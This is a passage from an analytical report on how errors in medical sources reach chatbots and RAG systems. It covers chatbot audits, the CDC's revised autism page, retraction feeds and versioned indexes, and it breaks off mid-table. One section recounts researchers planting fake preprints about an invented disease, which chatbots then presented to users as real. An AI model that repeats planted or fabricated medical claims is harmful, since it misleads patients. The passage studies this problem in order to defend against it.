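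The order of the studies made no significant difference, unlike the order of web pages for GPT-4o. This may be because the MedEvidence prompt asked models to explain their reasoning before answering, while Zhang and colleagues allowed only a yes or no. But leaving out the reasoning did not significantly change the MedEvidence scores, so the type of document may matter more.

All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may weigh evidence better. GPT-5.6 Sol did well when Zeng and colleagues asked it to update recommendations, but a guideline panel had already selected and interpreted the evidence it used. A developer who indexes individual studies leaves that selection and interpretation to the model. Indexing reviews and guidelines avoids much of this work, but the model then inherits the reviewers' mistakes.

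MedEvidence also doesn't test whether a model can judge if a finding applies to other patients, which is the judgment that went wrong with stockings. Its questions cover only what a set of studies found.

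## How a source's mistake spreads through systems in use

In these experiments, researchers chose the documents, but a public chatbot searches the web and cites what it finds, which can include advertising, hoaxes and official pages that have changed for the worse. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) cites a poll in which one in three adults turned to chatbots for health information, so a mistake on a page that chatbots often cite can reach many people.

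### Where chatbots get their health information

EMARKETER's *AI chatbots answer health queries using a mix of health media* describes a study of 5,472 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity gave in August 2025. The chatbots most often cited health media such as Mayo Clinic and Healthline. These sites explain medicine to the public, mostly by summarising other people's guidelines and studies. If a guideline is wrong, several sites may repeat its advice, and a chatbot that cites three of them will seem to have three independent sources even though all three rely on the same guideline.

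The mix of sources changes with the question. Jeremy Snyder and others at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem cells as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Their 540 queries across five cities in Europe and North America returned 5,025 links. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), 49.1% of the links went to research institutions, 23.4% to businesses selling treatments, and only 3.7% to government and other public bodies. Snyder said many of the stem cell businesses make unsupported claims about treating these conditions.

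Businesses selling treatments accounted for 53% of the links Meta's Llama gave, 28% of Gemini's, 24% of ChatGPT's, 8% of DeepSeek's, 4% of Claude's and 0.8% of Grok's. All six could have searched much the same web, so the differences probably reflect how each company's system selects pages.

About 17% of the commercial links went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells. The researchers think these clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in more searches. That is plausible, but a clinic might also write such a page because parents keep asking about stem cells, and it might even use the page to advise against stem cell treatment.

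These figures suggest that a second chatbot is sometimes a useful check. Llama and Grok rely on such different kinds of pages that they are unlikely to pick up all the same mistakes from their sources. But the percentages don't show how often two chatbots cite the same page, which matters more for shared errors. Two chatbots could each take half their links from research institutions and have no page in common, or they could cite the same few hospitals every time.

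Some systems search a much narrower collection. The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok and that it bases its answers on official government sources. This rule excludes stem cell clinics but leaves the chatbot few ways to detect a mistake in an official source.

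### What audits of chatbots measure

Most audits of public chatbots record whether an answer is wrong but not where the mistake came from. In February 2025, a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five categories: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*). Two of the questions were whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

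Two experts in each category rated the 250 answers and found 49.6% of them somewhat or highly problematic, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). The researchers had designed the questions to push chatbots towards bad advice, and their question about raw milk assumed a benefit when they should have asked whether there was one. The 49.6% is therefore not an error rate for ordinary questions. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested.

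The team also scored the chatbots' references, which were 40% complete on average. No chatbot gave a fully accurate list, partly because the chatbots made some references up (BMJ Future Health, 2026). An invented reference is the model's error, since no source exists. The ratings don't show what caused the other problematic answers. A chatbot that gave bad advice about stem cells could have accurately repeated a clinic's wrong page or misread a correct one.

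The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, three subjects on which many businesses publish advice to sell a product. This pattern is only weak evidence that poor sources contributed to the errors, because these subjects also have fewer settled answers, which would make them harder even for a model with perfect sources.

Other audits have found failures that better documents might not fix. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes one in which chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. In another, people discussed medical scenarios with chatbots, which reached the right diagnosis 34% of the time and recommended appropriate care 44% of the time. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* notes that this was no better than using a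 search engine, and that people often left out information the chatbot needed. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *AI chatbots unreliable sources for stroke care information* reports that researchers tested three chatbots on realistic stroke cases, and none met their minimum standard for safe, high-quality advice.

| Audit | What the researchers scored | Does it separate source errors from model errors? |
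|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots on topics prone to misinformation | Quality of answers and of references | Only for invented references |
| Six chatbots on stem cells | Who was behind each linked page | No, because a link to a clinic doesn't show that the answer was wrong |
| Emergency cases | Urgency of the advice | No |
| Conversations with users | Diagnosis and recommended care | No |
| Three chatbots on stroke care | Safety and quality of the advice | No |

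To separate the model's errors from its source's, an auditor would have to check each statement against the page it cites, and then the page against the best evidence. The second check is hard because the auditor has to know more than the page's publisher, so case studies of known mistakes are a useful substitute.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the kind of source a cautious developer would put in an index. Until 19 November 2025, its page on autism and vaccines stated that studies had found no link between the two. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes the revised page's claim that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". In a formal complaint to the health department, Larson (2025) quotes the page's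 "Key Points", which called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim".

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the updated page cited no new research and instead stated that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. A former senior CDC official told the newspaper that several of the agency's scientists had not known about the change. A spokesman for the health department, which oversees the CDC, defended the update, telling the Los Angeles Times (2025) that it reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

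Medical bodies disagreed with the CDC. Sean O'Leary, chair of the American Academy of Pediatrics' infectious disease committee, told the same newspaper that he did not know whether people could still trust what came from the CDC. KRDO listed the Academy and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists among sources of accurate information, and reported that Canada, Mexico, the UK and other European countries still held that vaccines do not cause autism. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that by August 2026 many paediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC, and that some were writing their own material.

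The revised page also contradicted itself. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but with an asterisk. In a footnote, the CDC attributed its decision to keep the heading to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, according to NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). KFF Health News reports that the chair had supported Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary after securing a promise that the CDC would keep such statements.

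A RAG system that split this page into passages could store the heading in one and the new claims in another. Its answer might then follow either the heading or the new claims, depending on which passage the search returned, and either answer would pass a faithfulness check.

Developers commonly choose documents by preferring official websites or the latest version. Either rule would make matters worse by ranking the revised page above the accurate text, which survives on an unofficial archive, restoredcdc.org. Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* cites the archived copy, dated 30 December 2024.

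ChatGPT does not seem to have adopted the new claim. In October 2026, Ross and colleagues at a University of Pennsylvania research centre informally asked it about the measles vaccine. It answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. It also cited the CDC for the recommended two doses, even though its answer on autism contradicted the agency's page. When they asked for papers on the vaccine's risks, it wrote that it would separate real side effects from findings that journals had retracted or later work had contradicted, but it listed no papers.

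Other tests gave similar results. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* found that models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths put to them, even when the user claimed to firmly believe them. In Wichita Liberty's *Updated*, a blogger who used Claude to help assess the CDC's revised page concluded that the old version was right. None of this measures the effect of the CDC's change. That would require asking the same chatbot the same questions before and after the change and recording the pages it retrieved.

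The claim that vaccines cause autism is also an unusually easy error for a model to catch, because researchers, journalists and medical societies have been rebutting it for decades. If an agency quietly changed its advice on a rare drug interaction, a model's training data would contain much less evidence against the new advice.

A chatbot that uses only government sources has less protection against their mistakes. America.gov has contradicted politicians when official data did. After President Trump claimed that the country required 72 injections for children, it answered that the US did not, and used CDC materials to explain that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. But that answer was only as reliable as the CDC's materials. CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* notes that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy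 runs. On launch day, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor, but a chatbot that draws only on his agencies can't give an independent opinion on their advice.

### A disease that someone invented

At the opposite extreme, a claim is so new that no other source contradicts it. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up bixonimania, a condition that supposedly affected people who looked at screens for too long and rubbed their eyes too much. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review.

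The papers contained obvious warnings, including a university and a city that do not exist and a line stating that the entire paper was made up. Chatbots nevertheless cited the condition as real within weeks, and mentioned it to users who described their symptoms, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*. Training and releasing a new model usually takes longer than that, so the chatbots probably found the papers by searching the web. AI Central counts four major chatbots that described the disease within two years.

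This was partly a source error and partly a reading error. The paper described a disease that doesn't exist, but a model that had read the whole paper carefully would have found the admission that it was made up. A system that retrieved only an abstract or a few passages might never have received that admission, just as a passage retrieved from a superseded guideline can arrive without the notice on the guideline's cover.

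The experiment can't show how easily a false claim about a familiar disease would spread. A search for an invented word like "bixonimania" returns only documents that use it, so a model has nothing to compare them with. A false claim about diabetes would compete with thousands of accurate pages. New drugs and very rare diseases are closer to bixonimania, since a search may find only a handful of papers.

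People repeated the claim too. Three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the fake preprints as genuine in a paper for *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. The researchers and reviewers had either not read the preprints or missed the warnings.

### What readers find when they open the link

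Snyder worries that chatbots present claims as "a sort of ground truth" with a small link to a source that looks reputable, but his study counted links and did not measure whether they made readers more trusting. In the evaluation of vaccine myths, experts rated the answers, but the researchers did not test whether those answers changed anyone's beliefs. To isolate the effect of a citation, researchers would need to give two groups the same wrong answer, one with a link and one without.

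The benefit of a link also depends on what people do with it. If a share *o* of readers open the source, and a share *r* of those recognise what is wrong with it, the share who catch the mistake is

*o* × *r*.

If one reader in five opens a link to a stem cell clinic, and three quarters of those realise that the clinic is selling the treatment, 15% of readers catch the problem. For bixonimania, *r* (the share who recognise the problem after opening the source) should be close to 100% among people who read the whole paper, so nearly all the failures would come from not reading it. Judging by the *Cureus* paper, even professionals may not read it in full.

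Opening the source helps much less with the CDC page. A reader who followed the link would find a real government page that supported the answer, and would have to distrust the agency or already know the evidence to reject it. Most readers might still accept the claim even after opening the link. The nurse who checked the 2005 guidance on stockings would have been in the same position, and that guidance had no asterisk to raise suspicion.

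Many readers would lack firm knowledge of their own. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism. Most people were unsure whether the claim was true, and an official citation could plausibly matter most to them. Checking a chatbot's sources therefore protects readers well against clinics and hoaxes but poorly against mistakes by trusted authorities.

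### When an answer becomes a source

A mistake could outlast its original source if people publish what a chatbot tells them and other chatbots then cite the publication. Researchers and journalists have documented several parts of this loop, but the two cases do not show the whole loop.

| Step | Observed in these cases? |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a false medical claim | Yes, in the bixonimania preprints |
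| Chatbots repeat the claim to users | Yes, within weeks |
| A journal article cites the false source | Yes, in *Cureus*, which later retracted the article |
| The article's authors found the source through a chatbot | Not established, since they could have found it with an ordinary search |
| A website publishes text that a model helped to produce | Yes, in Wichita Liberty's assessment of the CDC page |
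| Another chatbot cites that text | Not shown |
| A mistake that began with a model returns as evidence for the same mistake | Not shown |

The missing steps are easy to imagine, because chatbots already cite many kinds of website and a page need not disclose that a model helped to write it. Without that disclosure, the steps are also hard to observe. An invented word like "bixonimania" can be traced, since anyone who uses it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the hoax. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong dose, is harder to trace because it could have started independently in several places.

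The loop can also spread accurate information. Wichita Liberty's page defended the scientific consensus, and a chatbot that retrieved it would have had another reason to reject the CDC's new claim. But if that chatbot was also Claude, the page would not have been independent evidence.

Retracting the *Cureus* paper removed one source that spread the mistake, but any existing summaries or copies would remain. Bixonimania was easier to correct than most mistakes because its inventors knew it was false and could prove it. Search programs can now find coverage of the hoax, such as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, as well as the fake papers.

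## Designs that track revisions and retractions

A chatbot that searches the live web can find a correction soon after publication, but a system with its own index can use the correction only after the developer adds it. Until then, the system bases its answers on the old guideline or the retracted paper.

### From a new trial to a changed answer

For a new trial to change a grounded model's answer, a panel must revise the guideline, the developer must add the new edition to the index, the search must return the new passage instead of the old one, and the model must include the whole change in its answer.

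The guideline revision usually takes longest. NICE acted quickly on stockings, dropping its draft advice within about a year of CLOTS 1. A German-language guideline on a group of rare lymphomas took much longer, according to *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*. Its publisher, Onkopedia, issued one edition in 2021, began revising it in February 2024 and published the next in October 2025. A trial published in early 2022 would have taken more than three and a half years to reach the guideline.

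Developers control the next delay. If they rebuild the index every *R* months, a new edition waits *R*/2 months on average to be included, so switching from yearly to daily rebuilds saves about six months. In the lymphoma example, that would cut a total delay of about four years by an eighth.

To save more time, a developer has to use sources other than the guideline body. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points to reference works such as UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice, which are continuously updated with recommendations based on new evidence. A developer could also index new trials directly, but the model would then have to weigh the evidence itself. Models did this poorly when Polzak and colleagues tested them against Cochrane reviews.

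The developer can also partly control how the model uses the new passage. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3 4B to give updated evidence priority over older guidance, the share of answers that retained outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that included every important part of the change rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%. Answers retained outdated content most often when a revision changed how strongly or confidently the guideline recommended something.

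Wu and colleagues did better by combining retrieval with extra training that taught models to prefer current advice. Llama 3 8B's contradiction rate was 26% with both and 70% with retrieval alone. But the researchers acknowledge that a model can memorise a fixed set of recommendations, and a developer would have to repeat the training as guidelines changed.

### How a versioned index works

A versioned index records when each piece of advice was in force. The developer splits a guideline into individual recommendations and stores each one with its issuer, topic, level of evidence and start date. When a new edition appears, the developer adds its recommendations as new records, puts an end date on the old ones, and links each old record to whatever replaced it.

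NICE's advice on aspirin after a knee replacement can serve as an example.

| Field | Older record | Newer record |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | NICE | NICE |
| Topic | Preventing clots in hospital patients | Preventing clots after a planned knee replacement |
| Advice | Do not regard aspirin as adequate prevention | Aspirin alone for 14 days is one of three options |
| Level of evidence | From the 2010 evidence review | From the 2018 evidence review |
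| In force from | January 2010 | 2018 |
| In force until | 2018 | No end date |
| Replaced by | The newer record | Nothing yet |

Suppose a doctor asks whether aspirin alone is enough to prevent clots after a planned knee replacement. The question mentions no date, so the system uses today's. Before it compares any vectors, it removes every record that fails the test

start date ≤ date of the question < end date.

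The search excludes the 2010 record, however closely its wording matches the question, and returns the newer one. The model then answers that NICE lists aspirin alone as an option.

If a lawyer asks whether a surgeon who relied on aspirin alone in 2014 was following NICE's advice, the system uses 2014 as the date. The same test then removes the newer record and keeps the older one, so the answer is no. If the question is how the advice changed, the system follows the link and gives the model both records with their dates.

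The example also shows why the links are hard to build. The 2010 advice covered hospital patients in general, while the newer record covers one operation, so the older record also needs links to the new advice for other patients. A recommendation that the new edition omits gets an end date but no link. If someone asks about it, the system should say that the current edition gives no advice on the point, and should not answer from the old record.

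Outsiders have difficulty working out which documents replaced which. Zeng and colleagues started with the 3,411 guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had assembled, partly from the earlier guidelines each document cited. Many of the linked documents were summaries, companion papers or separate guidelines on related topics. Using strict criteria, Zeng's team confirmed 1,266 direct revisions, but had usable full text of both editions for only 379. Guideline bodies could provide these links much more easily, since they know which of their documents they have replaced.

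*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested a versioned index on 100 questions about software manuals and release notes. DeepSeek-R1 70B answered 90% correctly with the versioned index and 58% with ordinary RAG. On the 20 questions about a specific version, it got all 20 right with the index and 11 with ordinary RAG. The much smaller Llama 3 8B gained less from the index, answering 55% of the 100 questions correctly, compared with 47% with ordinary RAG. One possible reason is that the language model also has to work out what kind of question the user is asking and which version it concerns.

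The results may not carry over fully to medicine. Software manuals have clear version numbers, but several medical bodies may publish guidelines on the same topic, each on its own schedule. The team that built the system also wrote the questions.

Some medical systems already use parts of this design. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an index for rare diseases that stores a quality tier, dates and PubMed identifiers with its facts. Looking them up takes less than a second, while a complete answer takes at least eight, so the extra fields add little delay. *SentryLine* (2026) combines retrieval from the American Society of Clinical Oncology's guidelines with a check for advice that has changed.

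### Living guidelines and automated searches

A versioned index can't be more current than the guidelines in it. Living guidelines, such as those NICE kept during the pandemic, reduce the delay between new evidence and updated guidance. But somebody has to keep checking the literature, and *SentryLine* cites an estimate that PubMed adds more than 1.5 million articles a year. *Closing the Guideline Gap* proposes that AI tools monitor new studies and summarize benefits, harms and evidence quality, while human panels decide what to recommend.

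Language models already do well at finding the studies. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* tested a GPT model on 6,377 diabetes records, 210 of which were randomised trials. The model found all 210 trials and wrongly kept 870 other records, while Cochrane's standard search filter found 209 and wrongly kept 1,988. With only 210 trials, the model's true miss rate could still be as high as 1.7%.

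*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports a similar result for a living systematic review. The model missed no eligible studies and could reduce the number of records people must check by nearly 80%. Only 4% to 20% of the records it passed on were relevant, which is acceptable here because people can discard irrelevant records but never see the studies the model rejects.

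Deciding whether a study should change a recommendation is harder. Members of the Spanish team that measured how long recommendations last often disagreed about which new studies mattered, so such judgments would not provide a firm standard for training or testing a model.

*GUIDE* (2026) describes AI agents that search for evidence, grade it, and draft recommendations, working with human panels. But a July 2026 scoping review, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development*, found only three studies of living guidelines that use AI or automation, two of which described automated searches for new evidence.

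Slow index updates also do more harm when guidance is revised quickly. More than half of NICE's COVID-19 drug recommendations lasted less than a year, so many could go out of date between yearly index rebuilds.

### What a retraction feed catches

Retractions need separate tracking because a journal can withdraw a paper at any time, and models, as Thelwall found, rarely know about it.

The most convenient source of retraction data is a database built by Retraction Watch, a group that tracks withdrawn papers. Crossref, which registers papers' permanent identifiers (DOIs), acquired the database in 2023 and made it free to use. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, the group updates it every working day. Each entry has fields for the paper's DOI and PubMed number, the retraction date and the reasons for the retraction. Software can also look up retractions automatically through Crossref's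 API.

To use the feed, a developer stores a DOI or PubMed number with every passage, downloads the new entries each day, and blocks any passage from a retracted paper. The block has to be reversible because the database also lists reinstatements. The database's coverage of corrections and expressions of concern is less complete.

Matching retractions to papers can go wrong. In a sample record from Crossref, the publisher's entry points to the retracted paper, but the Retraction Watch entry points to the retraction notice. This may only be a typo in the example, but software that relied on such an entry would block the notice and leave the paper in the index.

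Databases also differ in which papers they list as retracted. *Reassessment of the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2024) reports that in April 2023, Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science differed on more than a fifth of the 49,924 papers that at least one of them listed as retracted. Combining the Crossref and Retraction Watch data should have removed some of these differences.

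### Reviews and guidelines that rest on retracted trials

Even a complete feed would list only the retracted papers, not the reviews and guidelines that relied on them. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials. They found 312 of them in the pooled results of 847 systematic reviews, and 38.3% of those reviews appeared after at least one of the trials had been retracted.

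The researchers recalculated 3,902 pooled results without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%. About 79% kept the same direction and significance.

Xu and colleagues then found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from the 68 most seriously affected reviews. These guidelines were not necessarily mistaken. For example, a 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery drew on an affected review but did not use its distorted comparison of two anti-sickness drugs.

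In another case, the distorted result bore more directly on the advice. A 2019 Canadian guideline on unexplained infertility advised against a class of drugs that includes letrozole, citing top-level evidence that they were no better than clomiphene. A review behind the guideline had pooled four trials and found no clear difference in the number of mature egg follicles. With one retracted trial removed, letrozole produced 0.20 more follicles on average (interval 0.17 to 0.23). A difference that small may not affect the chance of pregnancy, so the advice could still be right, but the evidence cited for it had changed.

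Journals correct few of these reviews. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, reports that 11 of 61 affected reviews in a sample from leading journals had been corrected or retracted.

A developer could also store links from each recommendation to the reviews and trials behind it. When a trial appeared in the feed, software would use these links to flag every recommendation that depended on it. A person should check each flagged recommendation before removing it, because Xu's results suggest that most pooled findings still hold when a retracted trial is excluded.

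Evaluations can miss the same problem. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems with

*R* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations given as support).

An answer with ten supporting citations scores 0.9 if one of them is to a retracted paper, cited without a warning, but an answer that cites only a guideline based on that paper gets the maximum score of 1.

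### Tests of time-aware retrieval

Without dates of validity, a developer might simply favour newer documents. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, tested several ways of using dates, including a formula that reduces a passage's score as the time gap grows:

score = similarity × e^(−*β* × time gap).

A larger *β* makes the score fall faster. The gap can be measured from the passage's date either to today, which favours new passages, or to the date the question is about. The team compared the two approaches on 897 questions about news, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

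| How the system ranked passages | Needed evidence in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 34.1% | 45.0% |
| Preference for recent passages | 20.0% | 38.1% |
| Closeness to the correct date, supplied by the researchers | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Closeness to a date that software found in the question | 33.7% | 45.9% |

The system performed worse when it preferred recent passages. Matching passages to the question's date helped when the researchers supplied that date, but when the software had to find it, it succeeded for only 37.8% of the questions and the gain nearly disappeared. A versioned index has the same weakness with historical questions if it can't identify the year the user means.

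The best *β* also depends on the type of information. In hospital records, Syed and colleagues found that the best value was zero for diagnoses, 0.001 for vital signs and prescriptions, and 0.05 for laboratory results. Intuition didn't predict these values well, even for vital signs, which they had used as an example of information that goes out of date quickly.

Gradually reducing a guideline's weight as it ages is reasonable only when nobody has recorded whether its advice still applies. At the 6% yearly loss that fits the Spanish recommendations, a ten-year-old recommendation would get a weight of e^(−0.6), or 0.55. But it should have no weight in an answer about current care if its issuer has replaced it, and age alone is a weak reason to mark it down if it is still in force.

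### A diversity score that favours new papers

The study of conflicting abstracts by Javadi and colleagues included a preference for recent work under another name. Its "temporal diversity" score was supposed to favour documents from different periods. For each abstract, the formula is

year score = (year − oldest year) / (newest year − oldest year).

The year score gives the newest abstract 1 and the oldest 0, regardless of which others the system has already chosen, so five abstracts from 2025 would all get the top score in a pool that ended that year. A real diversity score would be higher for an abstract from a different period than those already selected. The team did spread its initial pool of up to 20 abstracts across many years, but the year score then pushed the final choice towards the newest.

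The effect could be large. The final ranking gave the year score a weight of 0.30 and similarity to the question a weight of 0.49, and used the rest to penalise abstracts that resembled others. The newest abstract could therefore match the oldest with a similarity score 0.61 lower (0.30 / 0.49), if their penalties were equal. In a pool running from 1985 to 2025, a 2005 abstract with a similarity of 0.85 would score 0.49 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.57, before the penalty. A 2025 abstract with a similarity of 0.65 would score 0.62 and, with an equal penalty, rank higher.

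Javadi and colleagues didn't test the ranking without the year score, so their results don't show whether it helped. They found that abstracts from 2010 onwards contradicted the rest of their pool more often than older ones did. A preference for new papers could therefore bring more conflict into the prompt. Part of this difference may come from the method, which scores each pair of abstracts by its most contradictory pair of sentences. If newer abstracts are longer, they have more chances to score highly.

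### When the newest document is worse

A new study can be much weaker than the evidence it contradicts. Suppose a review pools trials with 10,000 patients and finds that a drug has no effect, and a later trial of 200 patients reports a benefit. An analysis weighted by number of patients would give the new trial about 2% of the weight, but a rule that used only the newest document would ignore the review entirely.

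Favouring widely cited papers doesn't keep out retracted ones. According to Prescrire, a paper on treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin has nearly 3,200 citations, making it the second most cited retracted article in the world. A system could have favoured it at first because it was new, and later because it was widely cited.

A versioned index avoids some of these errors because only an issuer can replace its own advice. A new trial, for example, can't put an end date on a Cochrane review. But the index would have accepted the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism as a valid replacement and blocked the earlier, accurate version.

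A developer could guard against such revisions by comparing the references in the two versions. If the advice has reversed but the new version cites no new research, software could hold the revision for a person to review. That check would have held the CDC page. It would also hold some legitimate changes, such as those based on a drug's price, so it shouldn't reject revisions automatically.

### Errors that nobody has found

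Tracking revisions and retractions works only after somebody has found a mistake and published a correction. The trials that Xu and colleagues studied were retracted a median of 21.3 months after publication. A retraction feed would have given no warning about a trial until it was retracted.

Mo and colleagues describe tools that look for suspicious studies before a retraction. One of them, the GRIM test, checks whether a reported average is mathematically possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 can't be right. The test would miss invented data if the fraudster calculated the average correctly.

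Broader checks can find more problems. For a Cochrane review of ivermectin, researchers also used their judgment to assess matters such as ethics approval, trial registration and whether the results were plausible, and excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials. When Thelwall asked models to find clear errors in published articles from eight journals, Gemma 3 27B reported errors in at least 97% of the articles from each journal. Some of the errors were real, but a developer can't use these warnings to choose between articles when nearly every article has one.

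None of these checks would have flagged the mistaken advice on stockings in 2008, because it did not depend on fraud or a retracted trial. A versioned index would have listed the advice as current until the guideline bodies changed it after CLOTS 1.

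## Designs that show disagreement between sources

Keeping an index up to date does not help when two current documents disagree. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) gives the example of two 2023 guidelines that contradict each other on whether patients with moderately reduced kidney function should take empagliflozin, a drug for diabetes and heart failure. If a system retrieved only one of them, the doctor would not see the dispute.

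### How software scores a contradiction

To build their sets of conflicting abstracts, Javadi and colleagues needed software that could detect disagreement. It splits each abstract into sentences and converts each sentence into a vector. For any two abstracts, it keeps the pairs of sentences, one from each, whose cosine similarity is at least 0.75, since sentences on different subjects can't contradict each other. A classifier then estimates the probability that one sentence in a pair contradicts the other. The score for abstracts *a* and *b* is the highest of these probabilities:

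C(*a*, *b*) = the maximum of P(*s* contradicts *t*) over all similar sentence pairs (*s*, *t*).

Finally, the software averages each abstract's scores against all the others retrieved for the same question.

The classifier might label two findings contradictory when both can be true. For example, one abstract might report that 10 mg of a drug lowered blood pressure, and another that 2 mg did not. The sentences share most of their words, so they would probably pass the similarity filter, and the classifier might put the probability of contradiction at 0.9. The same could happen with "stockings prevented clots after surgery" and "stockings did not prevent clots after stroke".

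Taking the maximum makes such false alarms more common. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of compatible sentence pairs, and two abstracts have 20 similar pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%,

assuming the classifier's mistakes are independent.

The published scores look too high. Of 28,389 abstracts, 15,964 (56%) had an average score of 0.6 or more. Each question had about 14 abstracts on average. If 14 abstracts took sides on a single yes-or-no issue and only real contradictions counted, at most six (43%) could average 0.6 or more, because only abstracts on the minority side could contradict that large a share of the others. Each abstract makes several claims, so the true share could be higher than 43%, but many of the contradictions behind the published scores are probably false. The team chose the 0.75 threshold to balance false alarms against missed contradictions,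 but did not report how often people agreed with the final scores.

A newer method compares whole findings. Lan, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale*, used a language model to extract the conclusions of randomised trials, link those about the same drug and disease, and look for differences between the studies that might explain a contradiction. They applied it to 224,756 abstracts and built a test set of 542 contradictory pairs of claims. In 64.0% of the pairs the trials had measured different outcomes, in 51.3% they had studied different patients, and in 35.6% the dose or length of treatment differed. Most pairs involved more than one of these differences, so a doctor who learns only that two trials conflict misses several details that might explain why.

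The method detected contradictions with an F1 of 0.744 (on a scale from 0 to 1), better than the sentence-based methods the team compared it with. It was much worse at identifying the differences that explained the contradictions, with an F1 of 0.482.

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution* proposes storing each guideline recommendation as a condition and an action. Software could then check whether two recommendations apply to the same patients before comparing what they advise. The advice on stockings after surgery and after stroke would not conflict, because the conditions don't overlap.

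### Counting sources that share evidence

Once a system has found a real conflict, it has to decide how much support each side has. Suppose a search returns seven passages in favour of a treatment and one against. The seven come from three guidelines that all rely on the same trial, while the one against comes from a fourth guideline that relies on a different trial.

| What the system counts | For | Against |
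|---|---|---|
| Passages | 7 | 1 |
| Issuers | 3 | 1 |
| Independent trials | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows make the treatment look much better supported than it is. If the trial in its favour was wrong by chance, all three guidelines would be wrong too, so they should count as one piece of evidence. A system can count them this way if its index links each recommendation to the studies behind it, which it would also need to trace the effects of retractions. It can then compare the two trials by level of evidence, size and patients enrolled.

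Guidelines that rely on the same trial are still partly independent, because each panel appraises the trial for itself. If three panels look for flaws and find none, that is some reassurance about the trial's design, but it does not reduce the risk that the result was due to chance.

Listing the trials behind guidelines can also reveal a weakness when the guidelines agree. In 2008, a search for disagreement between national guidelines on compression stockings after stroke would probably have found none. A list of the underlying trials and who was in them would have shown that nearly all the evidence came from surgical patients.

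### Three ways to answer a disputed question

*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system for questions about ME/CFS, also called chronic fatigue syndrome, a long-term illness in which exertion makes symptoms worse. In one test question, a doctor has heard from a colleague that there is evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy, and asks whether that is accurate. NICE's 2021 guideline rules out CBT as a primary treatment, while IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical evidence, reported a short-term benefit. Both had appraised the same randomised trial, PACE, and reached different conclusions about it.

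A system could answer in at least three ways.

| Type of answer | Possible wording | Main drawback |
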